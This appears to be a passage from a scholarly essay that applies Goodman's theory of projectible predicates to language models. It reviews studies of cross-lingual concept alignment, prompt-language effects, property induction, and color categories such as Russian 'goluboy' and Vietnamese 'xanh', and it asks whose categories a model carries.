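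The words came from Swadesh lists, which linguists use to compare the basic vocabularies of languages. The researchers gave each model one word at a time, with no sentence around it, and took the embedding from the last layer. For every language they calculated how dissimilar each pair of concepts was. They then compared two languages, *i* and *j*, with this formula:

dissimilarity(i, j) = 1 − ρ

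Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs of concepts, ranked from close to far apart, are in the same order in both languages and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the averages for all 3,240 pairs of languages, adjusted for distance and for the individual languages.

| Group of concepts | Number | mBERT | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociocultural | 59 | 0.874 | 0.922 |
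| Grammatical | 21 | 0.892 | 0.967 |
| Body, people and kinship | 67 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Nature and motion | 49 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| All concepts | 196 | 0.910 | 0.932 |

In both models, languages agreed most about sociocultural concepts and least about nature and motion. The order of the two middle groups differed between the models. The contrast between the top and bottom groups remained when the researchers used another classification, which moved 22 of the original 207 concepts to different groups. It also appeared in 89.6 percent of samples with 21 concepts from each group, but the complete order of the four groups appeared in only 33.6 percent. The sampling check used an earlier set of mBERT embeddings.

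The name "sociocultural" is misleading. The group includes the numerals from one to five and words for time, but also "wide", "heavy", "push", "wash" and "cut". Many of these words name common actions, which aligned poorly in the study by Thompson and colleagues. Kinship terms, which aligned well in that study, are in a different group, the one for the body and people. The two studies group words so differently that the agreement Wang and colleagues see between their results means little.

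The sociocultural group also includes five color words (red, green, yellow, white and black). Only 10 of the group's 1,711 pairs of concepts pair two color words, so the group's score is little evidence about color. The list has no entry for blue, and a term covering both green and blue could appear only as a translation of "green". The study by Loyola and colleagues found more agreement between languages about color, but it used a different measure, so its results can't be compared with these scores.

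Wang and colleagues also tested whether dissimilarity increased with the distance between languages. For sociocultural concepts, it rose with geographic distance in both models, by 0.011 per standard deviation of distance in mBERT and 0.008 in XLM-R-large. For comparison, the gap between the most and least dissimilar groups of concepts was about 0.05. For nature and motion, dissimilarity fell slightly with geographic distance in mBERT, and the relation was unclear in XLM-R-large. Less closely related languages differed more in all four groups, by 0.022 to 0.026 per standard deviation in mBERT and 0.016 to 0.021 in XLM-R-large.

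Similar spelling might explain the effect of relatedness more simply than a shared history of meanings. The researchers estimated relatedness from how similar the languages' basic words sound. Related languages often spell such words alike, and both models process words as strings of letters or word pieces. Dutch and Afrikaans could get similar embeddings partly because many of their words look the same.

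### A rank correlation of 0.09

A dissimilarity of 0.91 means a rank correlation of only 0.09. If we take two pairs of concepts at random and ask which pair is closer in meaning, the answers for two languages would match roughly 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It is hard to believe that speakers of different languages share basic concepts like "eye", "river" and "eat" but hardly any sense of which ones are alike, as this figure would imply if taken literally.

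The models are a more likely source of much of this variation. Both learned from far less text in small languages than in large ones, and a word without a sentence gives them little context. Wang and colleagues excluded Javanese because more than half of its embeddings were identical to others, and they dropped "moon" and "star" from the whole study because the Thai embeddings for both consisted of zeros. Less obvious defects would have stayed in the data. The results also depend on the choice of layer. For sociocultural concepts, average dissimilarity in mBERT was 0.874 in the last layer but 0.828 in the middle layers, a difference nearly as large as that between the top and bottom groups.

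A comparison of the two models also suggests that the results are very noisy. If languages really differ in how they organize concepts, the same pairs of languages should differ most in both models. The correlation between the models was moderate for sociocultural concepts (0.53) but only 0.21 for nature and motion. Languages may therefore appear to differ most on nature partly because these models represent words for nature least reliably.

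The researchers' permutation tests show that the languages share some structure and that the scores aren't just noise. The researchers shuffled the labels of the concepts within each language, so that the embedding for "dog" might be labeled "rain", and recalculated the scores 2,000 times. In every group, in both models and under both classifications, the languages were more alike with the real labels than in any shuffled version. But the tests only compare the scores with zero agreement, so they can't separate real differences between languages from errors in the embeddings. For that, the researchers would need a benchmark like the one Thompson and colleagues got by comparing English with itself. Newer models would probably help too, because *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, which tested measures of this kind in 16 languages, found substantial room for improvement with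 newer models.

Even accurate scores would not show which things each word applies to. Motion words are in the group with the least agreement, yet Wang and colleagues cite research showing that words for locomotion in different languages reflect the same physical distinction between walking and running. They also acknowledge that how people name things can differ from how they judge similarity, and that these results still need to be compared with speakers' own judgments. The best-supported finding from these studies is therefore that number words agree more across languages than most other words do. How much languages differ about natural kinds remains unknown.

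### Grouping and describing in Chinese and English

The studies discussed above compared words. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead changed the language of the prompt and observed how models group and describe things. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and an image generator from each company, and ran every task 100 times per model in each language.

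One task comes from research on cultural differences in thinking. Given a seagull, the sky and a dog, Americans more often pair the seagull with the dog, since both are animals. East Asians more often pair it with the sky, where seagulls fly. The first choice groups things by kind and the second by their relationship. The researchers scored the models' answers so that a higher number meant more pairing by relationship:

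| Model | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 |

Hu and colleagues conclude from the averages that the language of the prompt made no difference, and suggest that the relations between such concepts are stable inside the models. They report ERNIE's scores but not GPT-4o's, which can be calculated from the averages and ERNIE's scores. Each model's scores changed considerably with the language, but in opposite directions. GPT-4o paired things by relationship more often in Chinese, as research on people would predict, while ERNIE did so more often in English.

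Results from the other tasks were also mixed. Image generators drew more objects in a landscape when prompted in Chinese than in English (10.7 compared with 8.9), which matches East Asians' tendency to include more of the surroundings. But models describing a picture mentioned more objects when prompted in English (10.9 compared with 10.1), the reverse of the human pattern. When explaining why an employee was always late, the models gave slightly more weight to collective causes in Chinese and to individual causes in English. Longer answers in English might explain the picture descriptions, but not the choice of pairs.

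The language of a prompt can therefore change how a model groups things, without making the model group them as speakers of that language do. The evidence comes from two models, and repeating the same prompts 100 times doesn't show what would happen with other wording. The language seems to matter less for social values. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked four American and Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site. The answers mostly didn't differ significantly between English and Chinese prompts, but they did differ significantly between American and Chinese models.

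### Causes before effects

Languages also differ in how they usually order an explanation. Chinese sentences tend to put the cause first, while English speakers readily begin with the effect. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models pick up this habit. They wrote 400 short chains of events in both languages, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading. Each chain had one version that began with the cause and another that began with the final effect, and the model had to identify that effect.

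They concentrated on a small model, Qwen 1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters, and examined its attention, the weights that determine how much the processing of each word draws on earlier ones. In ordinary Chinese chains, the cause received the most attention. In reversed Chinese chains, attention went to the first event mentioned even though it was now the effect. Attention in English was more evenly spread. The percentages of correct answers were:

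| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |

The small Qwen model had apparently learned that Chinese explanations start with the cause, and it applied this pattern even where it didn't hold. When it answered correctly, its internal states at the end of a chain were very similar in the last layers across languages and orders. The researchers conclude that models absorb such habits in general, and Mistral's lower score on reversed Chinese chains supports this. But the larger Qwen models did slightly better on reversed Chinese chains than on ordinary ones. The habit lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 14 percentage points, but it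 had stopped affecting the family's answers by 7 billion parameters.

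## From naming a color to predicting with it

GPT-4 divides blue between "siniy" and "goluboy" when it names colors in Russian, and in Vietnamese it uses "xanh" for both green and blue. These results show which words it applies to which shades, but Goodman's theory is about how people use words to predict what unexamined things will be like. Someone can apply a color word correctly without ever basing a prediction on it.

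Almost every color experiment on language models has tested either naming or similarity, as Abdou and colleagues did with similarity. Neither shows what a model would predict about one blue thing after learning something about others. The closest experiments were Kim's, in which blind and sighted people judged whether the next gem would also be green, and the one in which GPT-4 estimated how many colors a type of object comes in. Both treated color as the property to predict and did not test whether people or models use a color category to decide which things share some other property.

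### Ten samples of a blue mineral

Suppose a mineral comes in many colors. A chemist drops ten light-blue samples into water, and all ten dissolve. An English speaker concludes that all blue samples of the mineral dissolve, and a Russian speaker concludes that all goluboy samples do. For simplicity, assume that English speakers would call every goluboy shade blue.

The English speaker's hypothesis entails the Russian speaker's, because every goluboy sample is also blue. Both can be true, so Goodman's rule that a better entrenched hypothesis overrides a conflicting one does not apply, and both may be projectible. The only difference is that the English speaker also expects dark-blue samples to dissolve, while the Russian speaker's hypothesis does not cover them. A dark-blue sample that stayed solid would therefore refute only the English speaker's hypothesis.

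The two speakers would disagree if each claimed that exactly their own class of samples dissolves:

| Next sample | All blue samples dissolve | All goluboy samples dissolve | Exactly the blue samples dissolve | Exactly the goluboy samples dissolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blue | Dissolves | Dissolves | Dissolves | Dissolves |
| Dark blue | Dissolves | No prediction | Dissolves | Stays solid |
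| Green | No prediction | No prediction | Stays solid | Stays solid |

All ten samples belong to both classes, so they don't support the claim that everything outside either class stays solid. But suppose the chemist also tries a green sample and it stays solid. This supports both "All samples that are not blue stay solid" and "All samples that are not goluboy stay solid". The second conflicts with "All blue samples dissolve" for dark-blue samples, so entrenchment now matters. It doesn't clearly favor either claim, because people have made predictions with both "blue" and "goluboy" for generations.

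The green and grue hypotheses conflict from the start, but no test before *t* can show which is right. The chemist, however, can test a dark-blue sample today by dropping it into water. Someone who starts with the less useful of two ordinary color categories can therefore discover the mistake, as long as more samples are available.

In Goodman's example, color is the property being predicted, but here it picks out the things the prediction is about. Even "All green samples dissolve" and "All grue samples dissolve" would not conflict, because among samples first examined after *t*, the first statement applies to green ones and the second to blue ones.

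### How a label changes a child's prediction

People use words to decide what else a new fact applies to. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed four-year-olds 20 sets of three pictures. One set had a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked more like the dolphin. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish", told the children that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin comes up for air, and asked how the shark breathes.

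The 19 children in this group chose the property of the picture with the same label 68 percent of the time. Children who saw only the third picture of each set, without the facts about the other two, were right 53 percent of the time, so they mostly didn't know the answers already. Adults who took a version with harder facts followed the label 86 percent of the time.

The effect of the word is clearest in another group, who saw the same pictures but heard the third one called by its lookalike's name, so the shark was called a "dolphin". These children chose the lookalike's property 88 percent of the time. Renaming the third picture reduced predictions based on the other picture from 68 percent to 12 percent, although this group saw only 18 of the 20 sets.

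Gelman and Markman also tested whether children were just matching identical words. When the experimenter used different words for the same kind of thing, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", children still chose by category 63 percent of the time. When they had to choose a colored dot for the third picture, which has nothing to do with its kind, they chose by category 57 percent of the time, not significantly different from chance. That gap is small for groups of 16 children. Stronger evidence comes from a later experiment, where children chose by category only 49 percent of the time when asked about properties that depend on size or shape, such as weight. At least some of them understood that a shared name is a better guide to how an animal breathes than to how much it weighs.

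Color words probably vary in the same way, since a berry's color is a better guide to its ripeness than to its weight. But all the children heard English labels. To find out whether speakers of different languages make different predictions, researchers have to give them the same problem in their own languages.

### Chinese classifiers and shared bacteria

Saalbach and Imai (2007), in *Scope of Linguistic Influence*, did this with students in Beijing and Berlin. Chinese requires a classifier between a number and the noun it counts. The classifier "tiao", for example, goes with snakes, fish, ropes and rivers, which are all long and thin or flexible. Classifiers thus form groups that cut across natural kinds. German has no such system.

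The researchers paired each of 14 objects with four others. For example, they paired "flower" with "tree" (a similar kind of thing), "vase" (something found with flowers), "cloud" (which takes the same classifier) and "cup" (unrelated). One group of 37 Chinese and 38 German students rated how similar the objects in some pairs were, and how likely the objects in other pairs were to carry the same bacteria. A separate group of 23 Chinese and 22 German students learned that the first object had an important "property X" and rated how likely the second was to have it too.

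The Chinese students gave higher ratings overall, so Saalbach and Imai converted each person's ratings to standard deviations from that person's average. The table shows how far the average rating for same-classifier pairs and same-kind pairs exceeded the average for unrelated pairs:

| Task | Same classifier, Chinese | Same classifier, German | Same kind, Chinese | Same kind, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
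| Similarity | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| Same bacteria | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Property X | 0.45 | 0.26 | 1.86 | 1.73 |

Sharing a classifier made objects seem more alike to Chinese speakers than to German speakers, but it did not lead the Chinese students to expect shared bacteria. People know something about how bacteria spread, and sharing a classifier is irrelevant to that. They had no such knowledge about property X, and there the classifier had a small effect. The extra 0.2 standard deviations among Chinese speakers is about a tenth of the effect of belonging to the same kind.

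The Germans also rated same-classifier pairs above unrelated ones in two of the three tasks, so the objects must resemble each other in some way that people notice without the grammar. Later experiments with speakers of Mandarin and Dutch found no difference between the two languages even in similarity ratings. The evidence that classifiers affect prediction is therefore weak. The bacteria result still matters for research on models because it shows that a difference in judged similarity need not produce a difference in prediction. Measuring the distances between a model's color representations in Russian and English would not be enough to determine what the model predicts in each language.

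The experiments also complicate the finding that East Asians group things by relationship more often than Westerners do, which Hu and colleagues used to compare GPT-4o and ERNIE. Saalbach and Imai had students choose between an object of the same kind and a related one, such as the tree and the vase. Students in Beijing chose the related object 64 percent of the time, and students in Berlin 65.5 percent. The Chinese students did give relationships more weight than the Germans when judging similarity and property X, but less when judging bacteria.

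### New properties of familiar animals

Psychologists call this kind of prediction category-based property induction. A participant learns that some members of a category have a property and then judges whether other members have it too. The property is usually unfamiliar, so that the participant has to rely on the categories instead of memory.

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021), by Misra and colleagues, adapted the task for language models. The researchers gave a model a sentence saying that robins have an unlikely property, such as loving onions, and measured the probability it then assigned to the statement that all birds love onions. They did the same with penguins. People generalize more readily from robins, which are typical birds, than from penguins.

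Later tests found that models' predictions follow biological and other everyday categories. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these tests. Misra and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about properties, and found that the models tended to extend a new property from one member of a category to others. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on problems such as whether a property of cats is more likely to hold for lions or for giraffes. GPT-4's answers mostly followed the human patterns, while GPT-3.5's missed many of them.

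These results don't by themselves show that a model is using categories, because lions are also more similar to cats than giraffes are. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) examined both category membership and similarity by analyzing models' answers and intervening on their internal representations. Models were most likely to extend a new property from one category to another, such as from birds to sparrows, when the second belonged to the first and the two were highly similar. Separating membership from similarity would be even harder with colors, since shades with the same name usually look alike.

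### Categories without names

Familiar animals such as robins and sparrows are also difficult to use in tests, because a model's training text contains so much about them that researchers can't tell which facts its predictions depend on. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing eight things with made-up names and adding sentences about them to the training text of two families of open models, Pythia and Olmo 2.

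They arranged the eight things in a tree, which split them into two groups of four and then split each group into two pairs. Things on the same branch shared made-up properties, so the two members of a pair had the most in common. No sentence named a group or stated that two things belonged together, so the only evidence of the grouping was which things had which properties.

The models also learned a test property of one member of a pair, such as "bisder chubbles bragely", but never read whether the other member, "ruper", had it. For comparison, they learned other properties that each belonged to one thing outside the pair. The researchers then measured this quantity and averaged it over differently worded prompts:

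advantage = log p(test property | ruper) − average of log p(comparison property | ruper)

If a model gave the test property a probability of 4 percent and each comparison property 1 percent, the advantage would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A positive advantage means the model extends a property more readily to the other member of the pair than to something less closely related.

The advantage appeared in both families. It disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, so it must have come from those properties and not from the made-up words. A computer program could also reconstruct the whole tree from the internal representations of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2, and nearly all of it from those of a small Pythia model. Neither model's representations contained the tree before training on the new sentences.

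A model can therefore learn a category that has no name and use it to make predictions. Its color words in a language may not reveal all the color categories it uses in that language. Vietnamese texts presumably describe xanh leaves and xanh skies very differently, which could teach a model to generalize about green things separately from blue ones even though it calls both "xanh". The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because its eight things had no words like "xanh" that covered more than one group.

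When the researchers continued training on sentences that sorted the same eight names into different groups, the models gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never learned another. In separate experiments, a few examples in a prompt made a model generalize by a grouping that contradicted its training. But a multilingual model may keep two groupings instead of replacing one with the other, because it learns from many languages at once and each language has its own words.

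Unexpectedly, larger models in both families showed a smaller advantage with the same amount of added text. Larger Pythia models memorized the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this made learning the categories less necessary. The largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters and the tree had only eight members, so the result may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which learn from far more text.

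### Color and the language of the prompt

None of these tests used color categories to select the things a prediction was about, and none compared languages. Sobotka and colleagues wrote their sentences in English and based their made-up words on English spelling. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) studies how language constrains models' inferences, but it compares statements about bears, all bears and some bears. *LECAT* (2026) studies how training data affects whether models apply what they know about a category to new members, and whether they adjust this to the context.

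Work in other languages has tested related abilities. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gave models ten examples in Italian and had them choose the category. The models did better with specific categories, such as "abete" (fir), than with broad ones, such as "pianta" (plant). This tested whether models could recognize a category, not whether they would extend a new fact to its other members. Hu and colleagues compared Chinese and English prompts, but none of their tasks required a model to extend a new property from one thing to another. No published experiment appears to have had a model make the same prediction about colored things in two languages.

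The mineral example could be turned into such a test. A researcher would choose three blues at equal steps in CIELAB, with the Russian boundary between the second and the third. The model would learn that samples of the second shade dissolve and then estimate how likely samples of the first and third are to dissolve. If only similarity mattered, the two estimates should be about equal in any language. If the estimate for the third shade fell below that for the first in Russian but not in English, the Russian categories would have affected the prediction.

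The prompts would have to give color codes instead of names. "Ten goluboy samples dissolved" is more specific than "Ten blue samples dissolved," so a model could answer the two prompts differently for that reason alone. The choice of property also matters, because a model that knows a lot about solubility might ignore color in both languages, as the Chinese students ignored classifiers when they thought about bacteria. An invented property would be more likely to reveal an effect of language, but we would learn less about how the model reasons when it has relevant knowledge.

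For Vietnamese, the researcher would choose the shades so that the English boundary between green and blue falls between the second and third. The expected pattern is then the reverse of the Russian one, with the estimate dropping at the third shade in English but not in Vietnamese. If it dropped in both languages, the model would be separating green from blue in its predictions even though it called both "xanh".

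## Whose categories a model carries

Goodman measured entrenchment by a community's past predictions, and he rarely had to ask which community. For a Norman farmer talking about his apples, the answer is obvious. A language model learns from the writing of many communities, some of which divide the colors differently, so anyone who applies Goodman's theory to a model has to decide whose predictions count. There are at least five answers:

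- Dominant language: the categories belong to the community that wrote most of the training text, whatever the language of the prompt.
- Language in use: they belong to the community whose language the model is using at the moment.
- Pool: they belong to all the communities together, with their histories added up.
- No particular community: human perception or the demands of efficient communication fix the categories, so it hardly matters who wrote the text.
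- The model itself: training produces categories that no community has used.

Each answer could describe what a model does or recommend what it should do. In *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Dorst (2014) separates identifying the projectible predicates from justifying their use, which Goodman's view of justification made a single task. Experiments can show which classes a model's answers follow, but not whose practice the answers ought to follow.

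Counting past predictions is also harder in a model's case. Goodman meant to count only a word's uses in predictions, but training text also has color words in poems, catalogs and insults. Dorst notes that Goodman admitted the distinction between predictive and other uses was inexact, and that Goodman treated entrenchment as tradition of use in a 1960 reply to two critics. On that looser reading, the amount of training text that uses a class is a rough measure of how entrenched the class is for the model.

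### The dominant language and the writers of sample answers

Llama 2's training text contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese, so the categories that English writers use would shape nearly everything the model learned. It might attach words from languages with less training text to English categories, much as a beginner in Russian treats "siniy" as a word for blue. When Llama 2 translated from French to Chinese, the English word "flower" appeared in its middle layers. This supports that possibility, although the word may reflect a default output language more than an English concept.

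GPT-4's use of "xanh" is evidence against the dominant-language answer, since GPT-4 applied the word about as widely as Vietnamese speakers do. That answer can still be right only if GPT-4 keeps separate English categories for green and blue internally and merges them when it produces the word, which nobody has tested. There may also be no single dominant community, since Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the uneven color vocabularies of the models they tested to training data that favors both English and Chinese.

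A narrower version of this answer is that a model's categories are decided by the people who wrote its instruction-tuning data, the sample requests and answers that teach it how to respond. These writers may be few, but their answers are arguably the nearest thing in the training data to an accepted practice, because developers chose them as the right responses. Imel and Zaslavsky support this view with their finding that instruction-tuned models generally match English color naming better than base models do. However, Olmo 2's agreement with English rose sharply before instruction tuning proper, probably because the model had already learned the categories, which counts against the view.

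The people who write sample answers could still influence which of its learned categories a model uses, especially if they all write in English. If another model wrote the sample answers, the categories in them depend on that model's training text.

### The language in use

Goodman's own view fits this answer best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects his theory of projection with what he called irrealism, the view that there are many right versions of the world and no ready-made world behind them. The Earth is at rest in one version and moves in another, and Goodman accepted both as true. Someone working within one version need not average its predicates with those of another. A bilingual person who speaks Vietnamese in the morning and English in the afternoon similarly takes part in two practices, each with its own record, and a model could do the same.

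The result for "xanh" supports this answer and, just as directly, counts against the dominance of English. But in German, GPT-4 also relied heavily on "türkis" (turquoise), a category that German speakers barely used, so its categories were not simply those of the people whose language it was using. Outside color, ERNIE paired things by relationship more often in English than in Chinese, the reverse of what research on people would predict.

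Deciding which language is in use can also be difficult. Suppose a Vietnamese dyer asks a model for a prediction, writing in English because the answers are better. She may be thinking of cloth she would call xanh, and the people who will act on the prediction all speak Vietnamese. Goodman's theory concerns practices, and the prediction serves a Vietnamese practice, so the theory gives no clear reason to go by the language of the prompt.

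### Adding the histories together

The best argument for pooling is Goodman's rule that coextensive predicates share their entrenchment. The rule already combines the histories of words from different languages when those words apply to the same things, and it does not require ignoring a language whose words don't match.

Suppose three languages contribute 60, 25 and 15 past projections about blue things. The first two each have one word for the whole class of blue things. The third divides the class into light blue and dark blue, as Russian does, with 8 of its projections about light blue and 7 about dark blue.

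| Histories counted | Undivided blue | Light blue | Dark blue | Best entrenched class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three added | 85 | 8 | 7 | Undivided blue |
| First language only | 60 | 0 | 0 | Undivided blue |
| Second language only | 25 | 0 | 0 | Undivided blue |
| Third language only | 0 | 8 | 7 | Light blue, narrowly ahead of dark blue |

The choice matters when hypotheses conflict. In the mineral example, ten light-blue samples dissolved and a green one stayed solid. "All blue samples dissolve" and "All samples that are not light blue stay solid" both fit these results but make opposite predictions about dark-blue samples. For simplicity, we assume that "not light blue" is as well entrenched as "light blue", and "dissolves" as well entrenched as "stays solid". If we add the histories, undivided blue beats light blue by 85 to 8, and a model should predict in every language that a dark-blue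 sample will dissolve. If we keep the languages separate, it should predict this in the first two languages and the opposite in the third, where light blue wins by 8 to 0.

In this example the pool matches the largest community, but it doesn't have to. If the numbers were 40, 35 and 25, and only the largest community split blue, the other two would outvote it 60 to 40.

Pooling also puts communities with finer distinctions at a disadvantage. In the original example, giving the third language six times as much weight would raise its total to 90, more than the other two combined. But its light-blue class would have only 48, still less than the coarser class's 85, and would need more than ten times its original weight to win. The coarser class wins partly because its users have not divided their record, and this does not show that it predicts better.

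Another problem is that words in different languages rarely apply to exactly the same things. If the second language's word for blue also covered a few turquoise shades, Goodman's rule would no longer add its 25 projections to the other 60. Applied strictly, the rule might leave very little to pool across real languages. Someone could give partial credit for near matches, but would then need a rule for how close a match must be.

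The bilingual network that Monroe and colleagues trained gives this answer some support, since some of its Chinese categories moved toward the English ones. But complete pooling would have produced the same categories in both languages, and the network kept most of the differences between the two vocabularies. GPT-4 also splits blue in Russian, although it uses a single "blue" in English.

### Shared perception and efficient codes

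It may matter little which community's categories a model carries if people share the same sense of similarity, as Quine thought, and every language has to balance accuracy against effort. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) argue that this balance explains color naming across languages. As the weight on accuracy increases, the best possible naming system changes in abrupt steps, and they suggest that vocabularies could develop by this route.

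The theory also applies beyond color. Carlsson and colleagues cite later work that found the same kind of efficiency in names for containers, in distinctions between persons such as "I" and "you", and in grammatical number, tense and evidentiality (the marking of how a speaker knows something). A model that had to solve the same problem might reach similar categories whatever language it learned from. Gemini's chains of invented color words support this idea, since they began with random names and ended with efficient systems that resembled human ones.

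GPT-4's answers in Vietnamese and English count against it, because the boundaries differed even though the chips and their codes were the same. The theory also doesn't specify how much weight to give accuracy, so a vocabulary with one word covering green and blue and a vocabulary with a separate word for each can both be efficient. Something else has to determine which one a model uses, and for people that has been the practice of a community.

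Goodman had a more basic objection to Quine, which Dorst reconstructs from a 1972 passage. Anyone who claims that people are born with a tendency to pick out certain classes has to say what distinguishes those classes from the rest. But that distinguishing feature would already be the test of projectibility, so the inborn tendency would add nothing. Goodman thought there was no such feature, and he attributed our actual categories to "chance choices sanctified by habit".

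This objection is much stronger for grue than for ordinary colors. Green and blue surfaces reflect different light, so people can tend to respond to them differently without putting the difference into words. Before *t*, however, every green thing examined is also grue, so the eye has no difference to respond to. Shared perception can therefore help explain where color boundaries fall, but it does not answer Goodman's riddle. It can also influence a text-only model, though only through what sighted people have written.

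### Categories that no community has used

Many different curves can pass through any finite set of points on a graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* uses this comparison to show that Goodman's problem affects every inference from limited data. Training text is also limited, so it is compatible with many ways of classifying new cases. A model's design and training must determine which one it uses, and nothing guarantees that this classification will match any human practice.

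In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) finds evidence for such a mismatch in networks that classify images. Slightly altering an image can make these networks misclassify it. In a well-known case, a change that people can't see led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. The networks evidently use features that people can't recognize but that carry real information about the world, though researchers first assumed that the networks had learned accidental details of their training images. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered images of this sort and found that they classified new, ordinary images well. When the researchers removed the unrecognizable features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate.

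Buckner connects this with Quine, who defended our inborn sense of similarity because it works and expected mature science to outgrow it. If features that no human can perceive work better, a follower of Quine has little reason to reject them. But Buckner cautions that these features could be artifacts rather than properties of the objects themselves. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, comes from the camera but can still help with prediction. GPT-4's oversized turquoise category might be similar. It could reflect how web pages label color codes, and so predict web text better than it predicts which color word a German would use for a shirt.

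Shani and colleagues grouped models' representations of everyday items into clusters and scored the clusters on how well they balance compression against loss of detail. The models' clusters scored better than human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers suggest that human categories serve flexible thinking more than compression. But the clustering method probably contributes to the difference, because it minimizes variation within clusters, and clusters with less variation score better.

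Sobotka and colleagues provide the clearest support for this answer, since their models learned categories that had no names and used them to make predictions. But the researchers had put the patterns behind those categories into the text, so the categories were new only in having no name. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that vision-language models mostly agreed with people on the clearest examples of familiar colors, which leaves little room for an alien set of categories there. They also found that models give identical colors different names depending on the object, as English speakers do when they call hair red but would call the same color orange on a paint chip.

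### Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

Asking whose categories a model carries can suggest that every community has its own conceptual scheme, a system of categories that organizes experience and that outsiders may be unable to share. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make clear sense of this idea. He identified schemes with languages and counted languages that people can translate into one another as a single scheme, so a different scheme would be a language that we could not translate.

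Davidson rejected two suggestions about what would make an untranslatable language a language at all. The first is that it organizes the world. But people organize a closet by arranging the things in it, and a language that arranges things must distinguish many of the same things ours does. The second is that it fits experience. Davidson replied that to fit all possible experience is to be true. A rival scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he thought we have no understanding of truth in another language apart from translation.

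He then considered languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a yawl, which is a similar boat with its smaller mast in a different place. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" differently. We can interpret other people only by assuming that most of what they believe is true. Even then, we have no general principle for deciding whether a remaining difference lies in their beliefs or in their concepts.

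GPT-4's German answers raise the same problem. When it labels a chip "türkis" that Germans call "blau", it may have matched the color code to the wrong color, or it may use "türkis" for more shades than Germans do. One naming task cannot distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could gather more evidence by asking the model about the color in other ways, such as which familiar objects have that color.

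Davidson's argument does not rule out differences in color naming, however. He accepted that a simple predicate in one language may match no predicate in another, and said that we can recognize the mismatch because both languages refer to the same objects. For example, an English speaker and a Vietnamese speaker can point to one of the 330 chips and agree that it is xanh but not green. The five answers require only local differences like this one. The argument does count against the idea that a model prompted in Vietnamese switches to a conceptual scheme for color that English speakers cannot understand. It counts equally against the claim that all people share one scheme, since Davidson thought that we can't make sense of schemes being the same if we can't make sense of their being different.

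Goodman is a less obvious target than he might seem, because he also rejected the idea of a neutral reality that different versions divide up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But he concluded that there are many worlds, if any, while Davidson held that there is at most one.

### Whether anyone can read the record

We need to know which classes people have used before we can add up histories, or even consult one. Dorst argues that, by Goodman's own reasoning, we cannot know this. Like the Norman farmer's "vert", the "green" of past English speakers might have picked out the class of grue things. Pointing to samples does not settle which class the word picked out. Describing the class does not settle it either, because the extensions of the words in the description are open to the same doubt. Goodman could not appeal to a shared human tendency to pick out green things,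 because he had rejected that appeal when Quine made it. On this argument, facts about entrenchment are no easier to learn than facts about which classes matter in nature.

Goodman could instead appeal only to each person's own past use. Dorst replies that this raises Kripke's problem about "plus" and "quus". If only history of use distinguishes green from grue, nothing makes it true that a person was using one class and not the other, because the two must already differ before they can have different histories.

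Goodman could also reply by taking it as clear which things people's words apply to, since he observed at the opening of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that every explanation has to take something as already clear. Dorst finds this arbitrary, because the doubts Goodman raised about nature apply equally to words. But he leaves open whether Goodman proved that green and grue have all their features in common. They may differ in a way that nobody can put into words.

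The objection is much weaker for ordinary color categories. Speakers have already seen many dark-blue things, which English speakers have called "blue" and Russian speakers have not called "goluboy". Past use therefore distinguishes these classes, and a fieldworker can find the boundary with a box of color chips.

A milder difficulty is that speakers of one language often use the same word for somewhat different classes, as Lindsey and Brown found in the World Color Survey. The 60 projections in the example might be 35 with a class of blue that includes turquoise and 25 with one that doesn't. This is harder to check in training text, which contains the words but seldom the exact shades. Researchers have to estimate the classes from living speakers or from color codes on web pages, and the two estimates may differ.

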